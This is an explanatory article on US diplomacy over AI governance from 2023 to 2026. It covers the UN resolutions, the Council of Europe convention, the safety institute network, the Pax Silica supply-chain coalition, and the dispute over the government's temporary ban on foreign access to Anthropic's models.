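On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI governance, which the American mission to the UN had drafted. The non-binding resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and excludes military uses.

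The resolution asks governments to develop rules and safeguards for AI, assess risks before and after systems go into use, protect personal data, and encourage tools that help people identify AI-generated content. It also asks richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to the technology and the skills to use it. The firmest passage calls on states to stop or refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The resolution does not name any such systems, so a government accused of abusive surveillance can deny that its software is one of them.

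The Assembly adopted the text by consensus after several months of negotiation, in which American diplomats dealt with governments they often oppose, including Russia and Cuba. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the text, including China. Leaving out military AI removed the subject on which the major powers disagreed most. The emphasis on development probably mattered just as much, because many governments worried more about having no access to advanced AI than about losing control of it.

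In July 2024, less than two months after the unproductive talks in Geneva, China followed with its own resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. This exchange of support did not last into the next administration, which rejected UN governance of AI.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding agreement of the period came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The United States, an observer at the Council, took part in the negotiations. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States signed that day, as did the United Kingdom, the European Union and Israel.

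Parties have to make sure that AI systems respect human rights from design to retirement. They must assess risks, keep records, and give people a way to complain if a system seriously affects their rights. If a city used software to decide who receives housing benefits, for example, a rejected applicant should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision. Parties must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but the convention itself does not prohibit any.

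These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The clause was a compromise between the European Commission, which wanted the private sector covered, and the United States, which had argued for a treaty on public bodies. A country that chose the second option could rely largely on existing consumer and discrimination law. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

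The American signature does not make these obligations binding on the United States. That would require ratification, normally after two thirds of the Senate consents. Under the usual law of treaties, a country that has signed should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. This is a weak constraint that does not require federal agencies to carry out risk assessments, and nobody can use the convention to challenge an agency's decision in an American court. Even for full parties, the convention has no court of its own and relies on domestic oversight bodies and a conference of the parties.

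### The safety summits and the institute network

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognizing that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promoted a new American AI Safety Institute, which her department would run.

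A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would manage severe risks from their models. Four more have joined since, and twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an organization that tests AI models. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety.

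The departments of State and Commerce turned that agreement into the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they launched in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Commerce had the technical staff and chaired the network for the United States, while State helped convene the governments.

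The members chose to work on testing advanced models, assessing their risks and managing AI-generated content. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial test of Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how institutes in different countries could produce comparable results. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The network continued after the change of administration, but both it and the American institute dropped "safety" from their names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

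### The executive order and the smaller programmes

Biden's Executive Order 14110 put the secretary of state in charge of much of the work on an international framework for civilian AI. It also required the Commerce Department to consult State and others when defining which models developers had to report (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). Of the programmes below, the order specifically required only the research agenda and the development playbook, both within a year.

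| Programme | Date | What it did | What became of it by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights | July 2024 | Showed governments and companies how to include human rights in AI risk assessments | Voluntary guidance, now in the archive of the department's Biden-era website |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | September 2024 | Joined the department with eight technology companies, which together pledged over $100 million in computing, training and other help for developing countries | Announcement archived with the Biden-era website |
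| Global AI Research Agenda and AI in Global Development Playbook (tasks under the order) | September 2024 | Set research priorities and gave advice on using AI in poorer countries | The order behind them was revoked; their co-author, the aid agency USAID, closed in 2025 |
| AI Connect | Early 2020s | Ran workshops on responsible AI for low- and middle-income countries, with the Atlantic Council, a think tank | A second phase was under way in 2024 |
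| Science Envoy for AI | 2024 | Sent the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury abroad to build scientific ties | A temporary appointment |
| Freedom Online Coalition chairmanship | 2023 | Led a group of governments that promotes human rights online, including in AI | The Netherlands took over in 2024; Trump ordered a U.S. withdrawal in January 2026 |
| G7 Hiroshima process and OECD work | From May 2023 | Produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers; the OECD updated its AI principles in 2024 | The OECD opened a system for companies to report on the code in February 2025 |
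| U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council | 2021 to 2024 | Agreed a joint roadmap and shared definitions for trustworthy AI | Held its last ministerial meeting in April 2024 |

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the department's duties under the order but did not cancel the UN resolution or withdraw the signature made in Vilnius. The development programmes were more vulnerable because they needed staff and aid money every year. USAID had co-written the playbook and supplied $3.8 million for AI work connected with the safety network. It stopped running foreign aid programmes in July 2025, and the State Department took over those that remained.

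## From shared rules to an American-led coalition, 2025 to 2026

President Trump's second administration still wanted other countries to use American AI, but was much less interested in agreeing on shared rules for AI. The change became public at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which followed the safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. About 60 governments, including China's, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

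The White House turned this position into policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. One of the plan's three pillars covers diplomacy and security. Under the plan, agencies should sell complete packages of American AI to allies, resist Chinese influence in international bodies and persuade allies to match American export controls. Governments that keep selling what the United States withholds could face secondary tariffs. The plan also criticizes "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct from bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7. American diplomats had helped negotiate the G7's code in 2023.

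The change in U.S. policy took a few months to affect votes at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a panel of 40 scientists to assess research on AI, and to hold a yearly dialogue between governments. A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

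"Centralized control" is a poor description of either body, since their members can only write reports or discuss them. The more plausible worry is that China could use its many friendly governments in the Assembly to promote ideas that are later adopted in national laws and technical standards. The administration did not reject every joint text, and that same month it endorsed the non-binding declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi.

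### The reorganization

Secretary Rubio announced a reorganization of the State Department on 22 April 2025. He called the department "bloated, bureaucratic, and unable to perform its essential diplomatic mission", and planned to cut its offices from 734 to 602 and its domestic staff by about 15 percent. In July the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in the United States.

The cyber bureau, which had reported to the deputy secretary since 2022, began reporting to the under secretary for economic affairs. The department assigned responsibility for security threats to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, under the official responsible for arms control, and formally launched it in March 2026. Its five offices cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment.

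Former officials objected that this separated people who needed to work together. When a government chooses a supplier for its data centres, for example, economic staff may want to help an American company win the contract, while security staff worry about who could break into the buildings. The 2022 design put both groups in one bureau. The department can still coordinate them, but disagreements now have to go through two under secretaries.

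In April 2025, Rubio also closed what remained of the Global Engagement Center, the office that tracked foreign disinformation. Congress had let its legal authority lapse in December 2024, and the department had moved some of the center's staff to a smaller office, the one Rubio closed. He accused the center of helping to censor Americans. Its former head, James Rubin, compared the closure to unilateral disarmament against Russia and China. The department lost its propaganda specialists just as AI was making fake text, audio and video much cheaper to produce.

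### Pax Silica

The economic under secretary, Jacob Helberg, became the main figure in the department's AI diplomacy. In December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, a coalition focused on AI supply chains, from mines and power stations to chips and data centres.

American officials had already coordinated chip controls with a smaller group of countries. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese factories could still buy machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, and from Japanese makers such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron. After months of talks led by the White House, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own companies' sales. Japan's rules, on 23 types of equipment, took effect that July, and the Dutch rules followed in September.

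Those talks produced licence requirements that customs officers could enforce. Pax Silica covers far more of the industry, but its signatories promise much less. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they say they intend to work together on screening investments, addressing unfair trade practices and enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", give trusted partners access to advanced technology, and build secure cables and data centres. The declaration is not binding and contains no budget, deadline or quota. It does not name China, but it criticises overcapacity and dumping, and Washington often makes the same complaints about Chinese industry.

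Seven countries signed on 12 December 2025. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists them as Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other accounts list more founding members. For example, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories, probably because some governments took part before they signed.

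Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Commentators in India saw the initiative as a semiconductor club, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the department had always presented it as more about AI than chips. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway joined in the spring. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among the other new signatories that month, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new countries in June, while Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties. By either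 count, the coalition had about two dozen members by the summer.

The Dutch signature was probably the most valuable to Washington, because nobody else can supply ASML's most advanced machines. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that this should give Europe leverage, but that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position. Some Dutch officials and companies feared that membership would bring pressure to further limit sales to China.

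At the June summit in Washington, the department also presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, whose signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. It drew 35 signatories, more than the coalition itself, perhaps because it commits them to even less. A third text followed in San Francisco in November.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, about two dozen by August 2026 | Cooperate on AI supply chains, investment screening and the protection of technology |
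| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 | Prefer pro-growth AI policies to strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure through five working groups |

The San Francisco text is more specific than the original. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, describes two kinds of assets the governments intend to protect. One is technology that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage, including the knowledge needed to make it. The other is infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. The working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience.

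The ten signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow within days. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group "an exclusive small circle" and said it was politicizing and blockading the supply chain.

### Panama and the Philippines

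Two projects show more clearly than the declarations what membership might involve. In Panama, the department wants to build a cargo-checking system called the "Silicon Highway". It would combine customs declarations, manifests and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically, and use AI to estimate which are risky. Qualifying cargo would get through faster, and inspectors could spend more time on the rest. For instance, they might search a container of chips whose paperwork did not match its route.

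This could help catch smuggled chips, which export controls often miss once they leave the United States. It could also hurt an honest company that the software wrongly marks as risky. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises the questions of how such a company would correct an error and who would have access to the commercial data. Customs officers would still make decisions under national law.

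The department invited bids on 12 August 2026 and gave applicants only eight days to design a cargo system for a foreign port. It offered up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

The Philippine project is far larger. The government agreed to an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres in New Clark City, around two hours from Manila, for chip manufacturing, data centres and other parts of the AI industry. Supporters hope it will move the country into better-paid parts of the supply chain. According to Maxwell, officials estimate that it will use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organizations have formed a network against the project. Farmers and activists fear shortages of water and power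 and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people, and tens of thousands of people protested in November.

There was also a dispute over who would govern the site. In May the head of the Philippine agency that owns the land said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Whichever account is right, the episode hurt a project that Washington presents as an alternative to foreign coercion.

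### Money, commitments and chip sales to China

On 26 March 2026 the department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. In a statement accompanying the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked for a strategy covering Pax Silica.

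Even if the fund receives all its money, it will not build much on its own. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, eighty times the size of the fund. The fund could still matter if it paid for feasibility studies or took the first losses on projects that private lenders consider too risky. Its success should therefore be judged by how much outside investment follows, and there is little evidence of any so far.

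The weak commitments are harder to fix. A member can sign the declaration, attend the summits and still buy Chinese minerals or sell equipment to Chinese factories without breaking any promise. Defenders can reply that governments would not have joined so quickly under strict terms, and that working groups may produce firmer rules later. The chip controls of 2023 came from a few governments that controlled particular machines, so a small working group might achieve more than a declaration with two dozen signatures.

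American chip policy has made the coalition's purpose less clear. On 8 December 2025, four days before the first summit, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the U.S. government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. Officials who favour such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and pay for the next generation of chips. Critics answer that the sales would supply the computing power that Chinese AI developers lack. If Washington asks the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling to China, the Dutch could fairly ask why Nvidia is allowed to sell there.

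### The letter about choosing sides

In August 2026, news sites reported that the United States was telling 35 countries to choose between its coalition and China's. The reports trace to a single Reuters story by Michael Martina on 14 August, which was based on an American official and an undated internal draft. According to AsiaOne's republished version, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the American coalition would exclude countries that also joined China's framework.

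The draft letter was addressed to the signatories of the AI opportunity declaration. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Reuters could not determine when the letter would be sent or whether its wording would change, and the department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The Reuters story is therefore good evidence that officials were considering an ultimatum, but not that they delivered one.

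Kazakhstan had prompted the concern by joining Pax Silica in June and then China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In August it was the only country known to belong to both. It has minerals that chipmakers need, so expelling it would deprive the coalition of part of the supply it was set up to secure. Demanding exclusivity would also go far beyond the "shared vision" that was all most of the 35 governments had promised, and many of them trade heavily with China.

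### Selling American AI and opposing European rules

The department is also supposed to help sell American AI abroad. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department chooses groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates federal loans and guarantees for the deals, and is responsible for the strategy to promote them abroad. A foreign ministry of health that wanted an AI system for its hospitals could in principle buy everything from one American consortium, with financing arranged through the U.S. government.

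The order also makes the secretary responsible for encouraging "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries. American diplomats may therefore be selling a product to a government while advising it on how lightly to regulate that product. Many countries promote their exporters, but foreign officials will find the advice less persuasive if they suspect that a sale depends on it.

The EU has faced the most pressure. In 2025 American officials objected to its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and in August Rubio ordered diplomats to lobby against the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December the department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the law. The Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act in November, but American pressure was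 not the only reason, because European companies and several member governments had also asked for a delay.

More recently the argument has moved to cloud computing. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reported on 30 November that Rubio had told diplomats to challenge foreign rules that could keep American technology companies from winning contracts. European governments worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if the servers are abroad. France's SecNumCloud certification requires providers of sensitive services to be protected from such foreign laws. Moving an American company's servers to Paris does not solve the problem, because the company still has to obey American courts.

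### The "kill switch" cable

On 12 June 2026 the administration barred people outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. The models could greatly speed up complex hacking operations. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. The government lifted the ban later that month, but customers in allied countries had already lost service without warning, which gave supporters of digital sovereignty their best example yet.

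Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could turn off overnight. Asian technology executives used the disruption to advertise their own products.

Rubio's reply went by cable to American posts around the world on 16 July. ARY News' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026), a Reuters story, sets out the talking points. Diplomats were to say that the government had no "magic button", and that pausing narrow uses or testing a new model for 30 days before its release did not amount to a kill switch. They were to describe American products as the best available and attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money. They were also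 to stress that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure that would belong to foreign customers.

The argument about cost is the strongest of these. A small country that built its own model would probably pay more for a worse system, as it would if it built its own cloud services, and even a European model would depend on foreign chips. A government can reasonably conclude that complete independence is not worth the cost.

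But the cable does not address Grudler and Salla's objection. They were worried about losing access to models already in use, whereas a 30-day test only delays a new one. The June ban covered everyone abroad, so it was not a pause in narrow uses. Washington imposed it without a magic button, by giving an order to a company that had to comply. The cable did not mention the ban or Anthropic.

Owning the infrastructure would help only in some cases. If a French hospital runs a model in its own data centre and holds a copy of the weights, an order from Washington cannot easily switch the model off, though it might stop updates and repairs. If the hospital reaches the model through Anthropic's servers, owning a data centre makes no difference. A more convincing answer would have been a promise of notice before any future ban, an exemption for allied hospitals and power companies, or contracts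 that let customers keep a working copy of the model.

Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathized with the safety reasons for the June restrictions. He told Reuters that the sales pitch was difficult mainly because the administration had so often used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals. European governments therefore had reason to fear that Washington would use their dependence on American models the same way.

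### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for AI. Researchers usually reserve that term for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the official name also covers ordinary software, such as a program that sorts customs forms. The Pax Silica Declaration and the UN resolutions all use the term "artificial intelligence", so American diplomats now have to explain to foreign counterparts that the two terms mean the same technology.
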